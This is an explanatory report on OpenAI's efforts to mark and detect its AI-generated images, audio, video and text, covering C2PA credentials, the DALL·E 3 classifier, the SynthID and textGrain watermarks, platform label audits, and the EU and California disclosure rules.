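# OpenAI's content provenance efforts: C2PA metadata, the DALL·E image classifier and the Societal Resilience Fund

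## What did OpenAI announce in 2024, and what led to it?

In 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E, began attaching signed records of origin to the images its software makes. That May it joined the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains the open standard for such records. It also offered outside researchers a tool for recognising images from DALL·E 3, its newest image model at the time, and started a $2 million fund with Microsoft for public education about AI. This work concerns provenance, meaning where content came from and how it was made or edited.

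Once an AI-generated picture leaves the site that produced it, viewers may not know that it is artificial. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a lifelike photograph of a cat knows that the cat isn't real, but someone who sees the picture a week later on a social network, without a caption, has no way to tell. That hardly matters for a cat, but it might for a picture of a candidate taking a bribe, which the same software can often make.

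### Three ways to trace a picture

*Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the post in which OpenAI made its May announcements, includes an image of a fluffy cat on a chair in a cosy room. OpenAI could mark or recognise an image like this in three ways.

Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture. The cat image's metadata lists DALL·E as the source, 5 May 2024 as the date, and a change of file format. OpenAI signs this record cryptographically, which makes it hard to fake or alter. It is easy to remove, though, because a screenshot copies the picture without the metadata.

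An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the image itself that a detector can read but people can't see. OpenAI noted in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a letter to the US standards agency, that detection may require a secret key, and that someone must then decide who gets access. Watermarks are usually harder to remove than metadata, but cropping or resizing can still destroy them. OpenAI did not add invisible watermarks to its images until 2026.

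A classifier is a trained model that examines an image and estimates whether a particular generator made it. It needs nothing added to the file, so it can work on a screenshot. It can also wrongly label a human artist's painting as machine-made or a generated image as genuine. OpenAI's classifier recognises only images made by DALL·E. OpenAI told NIST that even a perfect version could not determine whether a competitor's software had made an image.

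### A failed text detector and a promise to the White House

On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released its first public detection tool of this period, a free web page where anyone could paste a passage and get an estimate of whether an AI had written it. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes the tool as a language model that OpenAI had trained further on pairs of human and machine passages about the same topic. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones.

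At those rates, a school that ran the tool on 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, would have wrongly flagged 81 human-written essays and caught only 26 of the AI-written ones. Ordinary essays may have been easier to classify than the test set. The tool was also very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and significantly worse in languages other than English, and writers could evade it by editing AI text.

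OpenAI stated all these limits at launch and warned against using the tool as the main basis for a decision. Teachers and others had been asking for a detector, and competing ones were circulating without a clear account of their weaknesses. OpenAI hoped that an imperfect tool with honest caveats would help. On 20 July 2023 it withdrew the classifier, citing low accuracy. It later added that it had also worried people would rely on the tool for consequential decisions despite the caveats.

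After this, OpenAI prioritised images, audio and video over text because it judged them riskier. It developed a watermark for text but did not release it. In an August 2024 update, OpenAI explained that the watermark survived paraphrasing but not machine translation or rewording by another model. The company also feared that detection would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid.

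In the notice withdrawing the classifier, OpenAI mentioned a new commitment to help users understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. This came from the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other AI companies made in July 2023, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to develop "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for sound and images, to build tools to determine whether an item came from their own system, and to work with industry peers and standards bodies on a common technical framework. The marking had to identify the service or model but did not have to identify the user.

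The promise did not cover text, and it applied only to new models more powerful than those already released, which for images meant more powerful than DALL·E 2. It also exempted the default voices of AI assistants and content that people could easily distinguish from reality. DALL·E 3, which came to ChatGPT that autumn, was OpenAI's first major release under these terms.

### Why OpenAI put a classifier first

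On 19 October 2023, OpenAI disclosed in *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT* that it was testing an internal classifier for DALL·E 3 images. In early in-house tests, the classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified images, though OpenAI cautioned that it could only show that an image was "likely" OpenAI's own. A week later, in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) listed this work as progress on the White House commitments and said it was still assessing watermarks, classifiers and metadata.

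The fullest account of that assessment is *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image*, a case study that OpenAI wrote for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of companies, media organisations, academics and civil society groups. When Partnership on AI published its first set of cases in March 2024, it noted that OpenAI was one of ten launch partners of its framework for synthetic media. In the case study, OpenAI dated its first serious discussions of image provenance to early 2023. Its trust and safety team wanted to reduce harm from the company's images, give the public more context about them, and match or exceed industry partners' commitments. The researchers behind DALL·E mainly wanted a tool that was accurate and hard to defeat.

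No method did all of this. Metadata was easy to add, and in principle anyone who had the image file could read its record. But OpenAI called current metadata approaches "easily evaded, even by unsophisticated actors", since taking a screenshot was enough to remove the metadata. Viewers also benefited from the record only if their browser or social network displayed it, and few did. OpenAI thought a motivated adversary could evade watermarks fairly easily too, though it expected research to improve them.

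The classifier still worked on screenshots and cropped images, but its weakness was limited access. OpenAI would run the tool and decide who could use it, so an ordinary person looking at an image would learn nothing about its origin. OpenAI accepted this, arguing that accuracy and durability had to come before openness because a tool that was inaccurate or easy to get around would fail at every other goal too.

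This choice best suited OpenAI's own purposes. The company expected the classifier to show how people used and spread its images, so that it could find abuse and adjust its safeguards. It called this kind of learning a primary indicator of success. The stranger on the social network would benefit indirectly at best.

The text classifier's failure influenced the whole document. OpenAI saw "significant risk" in any approach that gave policymakers, journalists or consumers a false sense of confidence, and said that managing expectations was perhaps its greatest challenge. It proposed to move slowly until a method's benefits clearly outweighed the danger of over-confidence. It did not say how it would judge when that point had been reached, except that methods would at least have to become harder to evade. It also mildly criticised the Partnership's framework for telling companies to add provenance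 signals without discussing the drawbacks.

### Why it adopted metadata anyway

OpenAI had already adopted C2PA metadata when the case study in which it described the method as easily evaded appeared on 12 March 2024. On 15 January, OpenAI (2024) announced C2PA credentials for DALL·E 3 images as part of its preparations for that year's elections. The metadata went live on 6 February for images made on the web or through OpenAI's API, and Silicon Republic reported that mobile users would follow by 12 February. The case study does not mention any of this, probably because OpenAI wrote it earlier. Partnership on AI's overview of the cases, *From Principles to Practices* (2024), does note that DALL·E had adopted the standard that year.

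Metadata had not become more durable. At the launch, OpenAI said that it was no "silver bullet" and that most social media platforms removed it from uploads. Four days earlier, OpenAI had told NIST that metadata created no meaningful barrier for people running disinformation campaigns.

In its letter to NIST, OpenAI said it adopted C2PA metadata because the cost was low and the public could check the record themselves. An artist could use it to show that a picture was synthetic. Camera makers and news organisations were adopting the same standard to vouch for real photographs, and OpenAI thought digital information would become more trustworthy as use spread and people learned to look for such signals. In May it added that it thought people would come to expect this kind of metadata. These reasons have little to do with catching people who lie about where an image came from. In the C2PA (2024)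 press release, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, talked about bringing the industry together around "shared standards".

On those terms, the decision is consistent with the case study. Someone with nothing to hide leaves the metadata on the cat image, and a platform that reads it can label the image. Platforms were asking for this kind of help. TikTok told the Partnership on AI that more metadata or watermarking by companies that make generators would "greatly benefit" its labelling, and the dating app Bumble said the C2PA standard would solve its detection problems if the whole industry supported it. A classifier that OpenAI kept to itself could not help either company.

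Outside pressure may also have mattered, but the evidence is circumstantial. The case study lists parity with industry among OpenAI's goals and mentions the "high expectations" of society and policymakers. The company had promised the White House something that users could benefit from, but at the start of a year with many elections, its only image tool was internal. Metadata was the easiest way to give users something. Other companies were also acting. In the week of OpenAI's rollout, Meta said it would label images from OpenAI and several other companies once those companies added markers, according to WHYY's *Meta will start labeling AI-generated images on Instagram and Facebook*. Google joined the C2PA steering committee on 8 February, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Big Tech’s watermarking plans are some welcome good news* (2024).

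But OpenAI had announced its plan three weeks before either move, so neither can have prompted it, though the company may have known they were coming. OpenAI never gave parity or political pressure as its reason for choosing metadata. In May, a VentureBeat reporter wrote that the company's provenance measures made sense as public relations, which is plausible but only the reporter's interpretation.

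The decision fits less well with OpenAI's fear of false confidence. OpenAI relied on published caveats, which had not been enough to keep the text classifier in use. This time, few people will wrongly accuse a photographer because of a signed record. The scheme is more likely to mislead someone who checks the cat image, finds no record and concludes that the cat is real. OpenAI warned NIST about this case, saying that the public could not assume every DALL·E image would carry the data.

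### The announcements of 7 May 2024

OpenAI's May announcements closely matched what it had promised the White House: work with a standards body, a tool to recognise its own output, and marking for sound as well as pictures. OpenAI joined Adobe, the BBC, Google, Intel, Microsoft, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic on the C2PA steering committee. It also repeated its plan to add C2PA metadata to videos from its Sora model once the model launched broadly.

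OpenAI opened the classifier to outside testers later than planned, and to fewer kinds of tester. In January it had named journalists, platforms and researchers as the first testers, and in February it had told NIST to expect outside testing in the first quarter. In May it invited applications from research labs and "research-oriented journalism nonprofits", but not from platforms, which could have checked the most images. The journalist Casey Newton, in *Inside OpenAI’s fight against deepfakes*, quoted Sandhini Agarwal, who led the company's work on trustworthy AI, as saying that OpenAI needed to understand the tool much better "before it's let loose in the wild". One concern was that the classifier might wrongly flag pictures from non-Western countries if its data contained too few of them. Restricting access was consistent with the caution in the case study, and it left the public with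 only metadata.

The fund with Microsoft addressed a different weakness, people's limited knowledge of AI. Becky Waite, who led OpenAI's election preparations, told Newton that the company kept hearing about this problem in conversations about elections in various countries.

OpenAI had already mentioned the audio watermark on 29 March in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), so it was less new than the May announcement suggested. The watermark was part of Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording, and was meant to trace leaked recordings back to the model. Only a small group of partners could create custom voices with Voice Engine. They needed the original speaker's explicit consent and had to tell listeners that the voice was artificial, while OpenAI monitored how they used the model. A month after the May announcement,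 OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) that the model was still not widely available. None of the three posts reported how well the watermark survived editing or compression, or offered outsiders a way to detect it.

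## What do the credentials on OpenAI's images and videos prove, and do viewers see them?

The C2PA record, publicly called a Content Credential, was the only one of OpenAI's 2024 measures an ordinary viewer could check. A valid credential is strong evidence that OpenAI's software handled a file, but it can't prove that a picture is true. It also helps only people who see it, and social networks often removed or ignored it in tests from 2025 and 2026.

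### How OpenAI signs a picture of a caterpillar

In August 2024, OpenAI demonstrated its credentials with a pixel-art caterpillar, which it generated with DALL·E and then edited to add a Santa hat. Under the current specification, C2PA (2026), software would build the record for the first picture in four steps:

1. It writes a set of statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. These can cover the tool, the time and any change of format. One field marks the caterpillar as the product of an AI system.
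2. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel gives a different code, and constructing another picture with the same code is practically impossible. Storing the hash among the statements ties them to this particular caterpillar.
3. It lists the statements in a summary, which C2PA calls the claim, and signs the claim with a private key that OpenAI keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered a statement, the check fails.
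4. It attaches a certificate, in which a certification authority vouches that the key belongs to OpenAI. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts. Without this step, anyone could sign a file with their own key and call themselves OpenAI.

C2PA calls the finished package a manifest, and software usually stores it inside the image file. A program that supports C2PA can check the certificate and signature and recalculate the hash. If the manifest includes a trusted timestamp, these checks still work after the certificate expires.

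Adding the Santa hat changes the pixels, so the first hash no longer matches. The software writes a second manifest with a statement about the edit, a hash of the new picture and a new signature. It keeps the first manifest in the file and lists the original caterpillar image as an "ingredient", C2PA's term for earlier material used in a new file. A viewer can see that DALL·E made the caterpillar and that someone edited it later.

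Viewers can fully check only the latest version, though. The file no longer contains the original image of the hatless caterpillar, so they can't recalculate its hash. The editing software checks the original at the time of the edit and stores the result, which later viewers have to trust.

The history can also have gaps. If a user crops the caterpillar picture in a program without C2PA support, the record won't include the crop. If the user then resaves the file in a program that supports C2PA, that program signs a new manifest for the cropped picture. C2PA says the new signer "implicitly attests" to the unrecorded crop. If an AI image loses its first record and then passes through an ordinary photo editor that supports C2PA, the new credential may be valid but list only the editor's changes and omit the image's AI origin.

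### Who decides which signatures count

OpenAI's seat on the steering committee gives it a say in these rules, but it can't set them alone. The committee governs C2PA, admits new members and, according to C2PA, approves the technical working groups and their plans. The project's charter, published by its nonprofit host, the Joint Development Foundation, gives each steering member one vote. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs the support of three-quarters of the members who have attended at least half of the last four meetings. The charter doesn't require members to release any product based on the standard, so a company can sit on the committee without attaching credentials to its content or showing them to its users.

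C2PA's newer conformance programme has stricter requirements. Early adopters relied on an interim trust list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026 in favour of an official one. To get a certificate under the official list, a company must submit its product for a technical and security evaluation. C2PA publishes the names of products that pass, and the certificate records how much scrutiny each one received.

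In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had become a "C2PA Conforming Generator Product". Someone outside the company has therefore evaluated how it creates and protects its signatures, and up-to-date checking software should recognise those signatures. But the evaluation covers OpenAI's software, and a social network can still discard a record from a conforming product. OpenAI's claim that conformance makes it possible for provenance to survive beyond the first platform is therefore too strong.

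### What a valid credential proves

C2PA bases trust on the signer's identity. A valid credential shows who signed the record, which tool the signer says they used, and that nobody has changed the file or the record since. C2PA leaves viewers to judge whether the picture is accurate, based on their opinion of the signer.

OpenAI's credentials prove less than a label such as "made by AI" suggests. In August 2026, OpenAI told users that a detected signal meant its tools had generated or exported the content. By November, OpenAI said only that its tools had likely "processed" the content, and that the signal alone did not show whether, or how much, they had generated or edited it.

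If a photographer uploads a picture of a flood to ChatGPT and asks it to brighten the sky, the new file can carry a genuine OpenAI credential even though the flood was real. A detailed edit history might make this clear, but a social network that reduces the record to an "AI-generated" label would mislead its users. Someone who wanted to discredit the photograph could deliberately make a similar edit so that it gets this label.

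This complicates a claim in OpenAI's August 2024 update, which discussed metadata as a possible way of marking text. OpenAI wrote that because metadata is cryptographically signed, "there are no false positives". It was comparing metadata with watermarks, whose detectors sometimes find a pattern by chance. Even a low error rate would produce many false alarms across billions of passages, whereas a signature will practically never match by accident. The claim is right in that narrow sense, for images as well as text. But a correct signature on the flood photograph can still lead people to a false conclusion, and a signer can be tricked into signing something it shouldn't.

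The camera maker Nikon had this problem in 2025, after it released firmware on 27 August that included C2PA signing for its Z6III camera. A photographer known as Horshack soon showed that the camera could sign images fraudulently, as reported in Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The flaw involved multiple exposures. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September, suspended the service and then told customers that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. Even then, some checking websites went on accepting the falsified images, as heise online's *Photo news* noted.

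C2PA's *FAQs* call faking a credential "infeasible" because it would require breaking current cryptographic standards. Horshack didn't need to break them, because the Nikon camera did the signing. The security evaluation for conforming products may catch such flaws earlier, but it can't guarantee that every product signs only what it should. With a camera, the danger is that a fake passes as real, while a similar failure at OpenAI would more likely make a real picture look AI-generated.

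A missing credential proves nothing about where a picture came from. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, because adding credentials is optional and trust also depends on the source.

### The privacy objection

World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns about what could happen when people come to expect credentials. C2PA metadata can include where a photograph was taken and, through extensions, who took it. People can remove some of this information but not all of it, and C2PA's own study of possible harms acknowledges that removed details "may still be accessible" in some cases. C2PA wants participation to be voluntary, but a company that builds the standard into its products could override that. The report also found that a missing record can lower trust in a file. If someone films police violence and leaves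 out the metadata for safety, fewer people might believe the footage.

C2PA replies that its core standard does not cover the identity of people or organisations, and that those who use the identity extensions should consider the privacy risks. It says it does not intend to create a two-tier system in which people trust unsigned media less, but it can't control how audiences or platforms treat files with no record. It also gives the example of a human rights group that removes a witness's details from signed footage before using it in court, which works if the witness trusts the group and the software.

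The objection applies more to cameras than to ChatGPT. OpenAI says its provenance signals contain no details about the user, the organisation or the prompt. Wider use of credentials probably poses the greatest risk to people who have good reasons not to attach them to real photographs.

### Did every Sora video carry a credential?

OpenAI extended its credentials from images to videos made with Sora. When it released the Sora 2 app in autumn 2025, it said that all Sora videos carried C2PA metadata and that, at launch, they would also have a visible watermark, a Sora logo that moved around the frame.

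Checks of downloaded Sora videos found credentials in some files but not others. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) confirmed that the newspaper's Sora clip had a credential issued by OpenAI, but reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the metadata nor the visible watermark. A user who tested downloads from the Sora website found metadata only in files without the visible watermark, which subscribers on the $200-a-month plan could download.

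In early 2026, The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reported that a Sora video kept its credential when downloaded with the site's button but lost it when saved another way. When the reporter gave ChatGPT a Sora video containing the metadata, ChatGPT replied that it could find none.

These tests were small, and OpenAI may have changed the software between them. But they contradict the claim about "all" videos, at least for the files people received, because some had no credential even before a social network handled them. The visible watermark was a weak substitute, since free services that removed it soon appeared online.

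OpenAI has since closed Sora. In March 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora used a lot of computing power. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said developers' access would end on 24 September. In November, OpenAI listed Sora as discontinued but still included the sora-2 model among those it planned to retire soon, so it is unclear whether developers lost access on schedule.

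### What happens on social networks

The Washington Post uploaded its Sora clip to eight major platforms, using the default settings for a new post, to see what happened to the credential. All eight removed it, so viewers couldn't inspect the clip's origin. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real. It put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, where viewers had to click to find them, and did not mention AI.

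One clip can't give a reliable failure rate, and some of the platforms had promised little. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat had no apparent connection with the standard. The removal of the data is harder to excuse, because Google, Meta and Microsoft, which together own four of the eight platforms, all sat on the C2PA steering committee.

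Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

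Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what Indicator posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. The other four platforms had improved since October.

OpenAI's content did much better than these averages on some platforms. IPTC, a technical standards body for the press, reported that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every OpenAI image and video in the March audit. LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67% because they recognised content from only two of the three companies, with LinkedIn missing all of Meta's and Pinterest missing Google's.

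The companies used different kinds of metadata. OpenAI and Google both put their AI notice in a C2PA manifest, but they used different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only the simpler version, which OpenAI used. Meta put its notice in an older photo metadata format maintained by IPTC. Instagram seems to have read Meta's format and ignored C2PA. If so, it would have missed OpenAI's credentials.

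IPTC advised AI companies to include both kinds, which OpenAI could do without waiting for Instagram to change. The March results may also be out of date, because OpenAI announced its conformance two months later and the conformance programme is built around newer versions of C2PA. If OpenAI's manifests have become more like Google's, Pinterest may need to update its software to keep recognising them.

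A platform can read a file's metadata, add a short label and then discard the metadata. Even if the label is correct, it gives viewers less information than the credential did, and they have no way to check it. Researchers have studied separately whether such labels change what people believe.

### Is slow adoption a good defence?

OpenAI said in May 2024 that the system would need platforms, creators and others who handle files to help retain the metadata. A Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that the company recognised that this would take time and that its work was continuing. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms already read the data but sometimes use it only internally, and that he expected more of them to display it. US government guidance from January 2025, *Content Credentials*, supports the technology as a way to protect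 trust in media, provided that adoption is secure and widespread.

Critics think the platforms lack motivation more than time. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they made it a priority. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, accused technology executives of not taking seriously the damage to people's ability to tell real footage from fake. His colleague Bruna Martins dos Santos said after the second audit that the whole sector still needed a common approach. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI was more open to the possibility that the companies faced real technical obstacles, but wanted them to name those obstacles so others could help.

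The defence is reasonable for platforms that are improving. Four of the five in Indicator's audits labelled a larger share of AI content after only five months, and TikTok joined the C2PA steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). The defence is much weaker for Meta, which already had a seat on the committee. In March, Instagram still had the lowest score and had not improved, and Meta's own AI generator did not appear to attach Content Credentials.

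## How well can OpenAI's detection tools recognise its own output?

Once a social network has removed an image's credential, people can only trace its origin by examining the image itself. OpenAI has built two kinds of tool for this. Its 2024 classifier estimated whether DALL·E 3 had made an image, and was usually right in the company's own tests. The tools it has released since 2026 look for a watermark that OpenAI's software adds. These should raise fewer false alarms than a classifier, but they can't recognise output that OpenAI didn't watermark, and OpenAI hasn't published their error rates for images or audio.

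### What the 2024 classifier could recognise

The classifier predicted how likely it was that DALL·E 3 had made an image. OpenAI took applications from testers through its Researcher Access Program and wanted them to assess how well the tool worked and what to consider before using it in practice.

In its case study for the Partnership on AI, OpenAI said it limited access to the classifier because the tool was experimental and it did not want to over-promise. It conceded that social media companies might need access if the classifier was to reduce harm, and it did not know whether outsiders would benefit much from it. Limiting access also makes any detector harder to fool, because a forger who can use one freely can keep changing a picture until it passes.

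In OpenAI's internal tests of an early version, the classifier correctly identified about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. It also flagged 5% to 10% of images from other AI models.

That last figure is an error rate, ideally zero, because the classifier was meant to recognise only DALL·E 3 images. Government Technology's *How accurate is OpenAI at detecting AI-generated images?* and ZDNET's *OpenAI's new tool can detect its own DALL-E 3 AI images* both misread it as a low success rate, as if the tool should have caught all the other models' images but caught at most a tenth of them.

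Edits made the classifier less reliable. According to Government Technology, it still caught 95% to 97% of DALL·E 3 images after cropping or saturation changes, but only 82% after hue changes, which are easy to make in a photo editor. ZDNET reported that OpenAI's Sandhini Agarwal had acknowledged the hue problem to The Wall Street Journal and hoped outside testers would help fix it.

The March 2024 case study had reported better results, with accuracy of over 99% on unmodified images and over 95% after common changes, such as cropping, resizing, compression, or pasting text or pieces of real photographs over small areas. The two sets of figures may come from different versions of the classifier or different test images. The case study didn't mention hue changes, which reduced accuracy the most in the results from two months later, so its 95% figure may not cover them.

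These averages can also hide a higher error rate for photographs from non-Western countries, which OpenAI worries about. If 5% of the genuine photographs in a test came from one region, and the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of those but only about 0.26% of the rest, the overall rate would still be 0.5%. Yet a genuine photograph from that region would be about 19 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown by region with its May figures.

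### Why 98% is less impressive than it sounds

A classifier's usefulness also depends on how common its target is. The table covers a hypothetical social network that runs OpenAI's tool on a million images, 10,000 of them from DALL·E 3. Its figures are based on the tool performing as it did in OpenAI's tests, wrongly flagging 7.5% of images from other AI models (the middle of OpenAI's range) and 0.5% of images not made by AI.

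| Origin of the images | Number | Share flagged | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 10,000 | 98% | 9,800 |
| Other AI models | 50,000 | 7.5% | 3,750 |
| Not AI-made | 940,000 | 0.5% | 4,700 |

The tool would flag 18,250 images, only about 54% of them from DALL·E 3. It would miss 200 DALL·E 3 images and wrongly attribute 4,700 human-made photographs, drawings and other pictures to an AI. If people had changed the hue of all the DALL·E 3 images, it would miss 1,800 of them.

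The same tool would be much more useful to an investigator. If she had 1,000 suspicious images, half from DALL·E 3 and half genuine, it would flag 490 of the first group and two or three of the second, so more than 99% of its flags would be correct. This supports OpenAI's decision to start with researchers rather than platforms. OpenAI could also have raised the classifier's threshold for flagging an image, which would flag fewer genuine images but miss more fakes. Its announcement gave only one pair of rates, so outsiders couldn't judge how good that trade-off would be.

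The access programme was supposed to let outsiders check such things, but it is unclear whether any of them published an evaluation. Neither OpenAI's August 2024 update nor its May 2026 post on provenance reports what testers found. The 2026 post calls the classifier an "initial research preview" that informed a new verification tool, but doesn't say whether OpenAI still uses the classifier. OpenAI has released newer image models since DALL·E 3, and a classifier trained to recognise DALL·E 3's pictures wouldn't necessarily recognise theirs.

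### Looking for a watermark instead

On 19 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. It extended SynthID to audio on 31 July. OpenAI still attaches Content Credentials to images, because these signed records can hold much more information than the watermark.

OpenAI opened its public verification tool on the same day in May. The web page now accepts images, audio and PDFs from anyone and checks them for OpenAI's signals. Images can carry both a watermark and a credential, while audio has only the watermark and PDFs have only the credential. In iGeeksBlog's *I tested OpenAI's image verification tool with ChatGPT and Gemini images*, the tool recognised both ChatGPT images the reviewer tried. One had no detectable credential, so the tool identified it from the watermark alone. OpenAI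 added the SynthID watermark for this situation, but two images are too few to establish a success rate.

The verification tool looks for signals that OpenAI put in an image, whereas the classifier inferred an image's origin from traces DALL·E 3 happened to leave. A watermark is much less likely than those traces to appear in a picture by chance, but the tool can't recognise an OpenAI image that has neither a watermark nor a credential. For example, it would find nothing in a screenshot of the cat picture that OpenAI made in May 2024, because the screenshot has no credential and the original predates OpenAI's use of SynthID by two years. The old classifier would probably have recognised the screenshot.

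The tool draws no conclusion when it finds no signal, because the file may be older than the watermark or too heavily edited. Some newer files also lack signals. OpenAI excludes API models it plans to retire soon, including gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5, and coverage through Microsoft's Azure cloud service varies by model. The tool can't check video. According to EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, journalists have tried uploading screenshots from videos instead.

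The tool also can't recognise other companies' output. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, warns that a negative result doesn't rule out another company's AI. Google partly addressed this in October 2026 by opening SynthID.com, which checks images and video for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, according to *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026). The site still can't detect output from generators that don't use SynthID.

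A tool can correctly detect that AI was used and still be wrong about what the AI did. Novak used Google's tools to create a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton with the McDonald's character Grimace. Google's chatbot, Gemini, then identified Grimace as an addition to a real photograph of the two men, although the whole picture was fake.

### How easily can someone remove the watermark?

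Research has generally found that invisible image watermarks survive light edits, but that a determined attacker can remove them, for example by having another AI model redraw the picture. OpenAI says SynthID watermarks can withstand common changes, but that heavy cropping or compression can make them undetectable. EBU Spotlight found that Google's detector missed an AI image after someone photographed it on a screen, and noted that internet users had built tools they say can remove SynthID.

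A test of Meta's watermark suggests that ordinary edits can make detection much less reliable. *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Reuters tried Meta's new detector in July 2026 on 40 images from Meta's own generator. The detector recognised all 40 originals but only 55% of them after the reporters cropped them to a half or a third of their size. Meta had advertised that its watermark would survive cropping. SynthID is a different system and may do better, but OpenAI hasn't published comparable figures for it. OpenAI was more open in this respect about its 2024 classifier.

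### What the law requires, and how the detectors compare

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to make the output recognisable to software as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. As Adobe Experience League's *The AI watermark paradox* points out, the act doesn't prescribe a technique, so companies can use watermarks, metadata or other methods. Indicator gave 2 December as the deadline for all providers, probably because systems already on the market had extra time.

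OpenAI has signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how companies can meet this duty. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the section in which companies promise to build a detector. The code of practice exempts snippets of computer code and any text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU rules. It applies to providers whose AI image, video or audio generators have at least a million monthly users. They must put hidden disclosures in the output and offer the public a free detector. The act doesn't cover text.

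That August, Indicator and WITNESS examined whether 13 companies had working detectors. They found that seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool, seemingly in breach of their obligations. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own generator. OpenAI was among the 13 and had a public tool, so it was presumably one of the six. Indicator's free summary doesn't name the company whose detector recognised every image, and individual scores are available only to paying members, so the summary doesn't show whether OpenAI's detector missed any of OpenAI's own images.

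### From a withheld text watermark to textGrain

Text is harder to mark than images because people can easily reword it. OpenAI hired a researcher to work on text watermarks in 2022. In its August 2024 update, OpenAI raised concerns about translation and non-native English speakers. It also said that users could easily defeat the watermark it was withholding by asking the model to put a special character between every word and then deleting the characters.

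OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons not to add watermarks to ChatGPT's output. In an April 2023 survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't, according to a news report on internal company documents quoted by the software developer Willison (2024). Willison thought watermarking put a company at a disadvantage without stopping cheats, who could switch to a model that left no mark. OpenAI didn't mention this problem in its August 2024 update.

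The AI Act weakened that objection within the EU by imposing the same duty on OpenAI's competitors. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) announced a new watermark called textGrain. A language model normally gives each possible next token a probability and picks one at random. textGrain prepares several altered sets of probabilities, each favouring different tokens. At each step, a secret key determines which set the model uses for its random choice.

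Suppose a model is equally likely to write "big" or "large". One set of probabilities could make "big" 70% likely and another could make it 30% likely. Averaged over both sets, "big" still appears half the time, so a reader wouldn't notice the change. But a detector with the key can identify which word the software favoured at each point. Over 200 choices like this, a watermarked text would contain the favoured word about 140 times, compared with about 100 times in an ordinary text.

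Real text offers far fewer free choices. A model naming the capital of France has to write "Paris", whichever word the key favours, so the watermark works poorly in short passages, mathematics and code. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reported OpenAI's results with the detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked text by mistake. The detector caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages about psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It caught only 17% when someone changed a quarter of the words.

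The psychology results may be better than average. OpenAI also tested all 24 official EU languages on a wide range of topics, with the same 1% error rate. Before OpenAI strengthened the watermark for the weakest languages, detection ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. English is one of the 24, so its detection rate was at most 69%, though the passages may have differed in length from those in the psychology test.

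textGrain is still a large improvement on the text classifier that OpenAI withdrew in 2023, which would have caught 26 of a school's 100 AI-written essays and wrongly flagged 81 of the other 900. If all 100 carried textGrain and the detector performed as it did on the 200-token psychology passages, the school would catch 80 and wrongly flag 9. But if the students had changed a quarter of the words, it would catch only 17 and still wrongly flag 9, so about a third of its accusations would be false.

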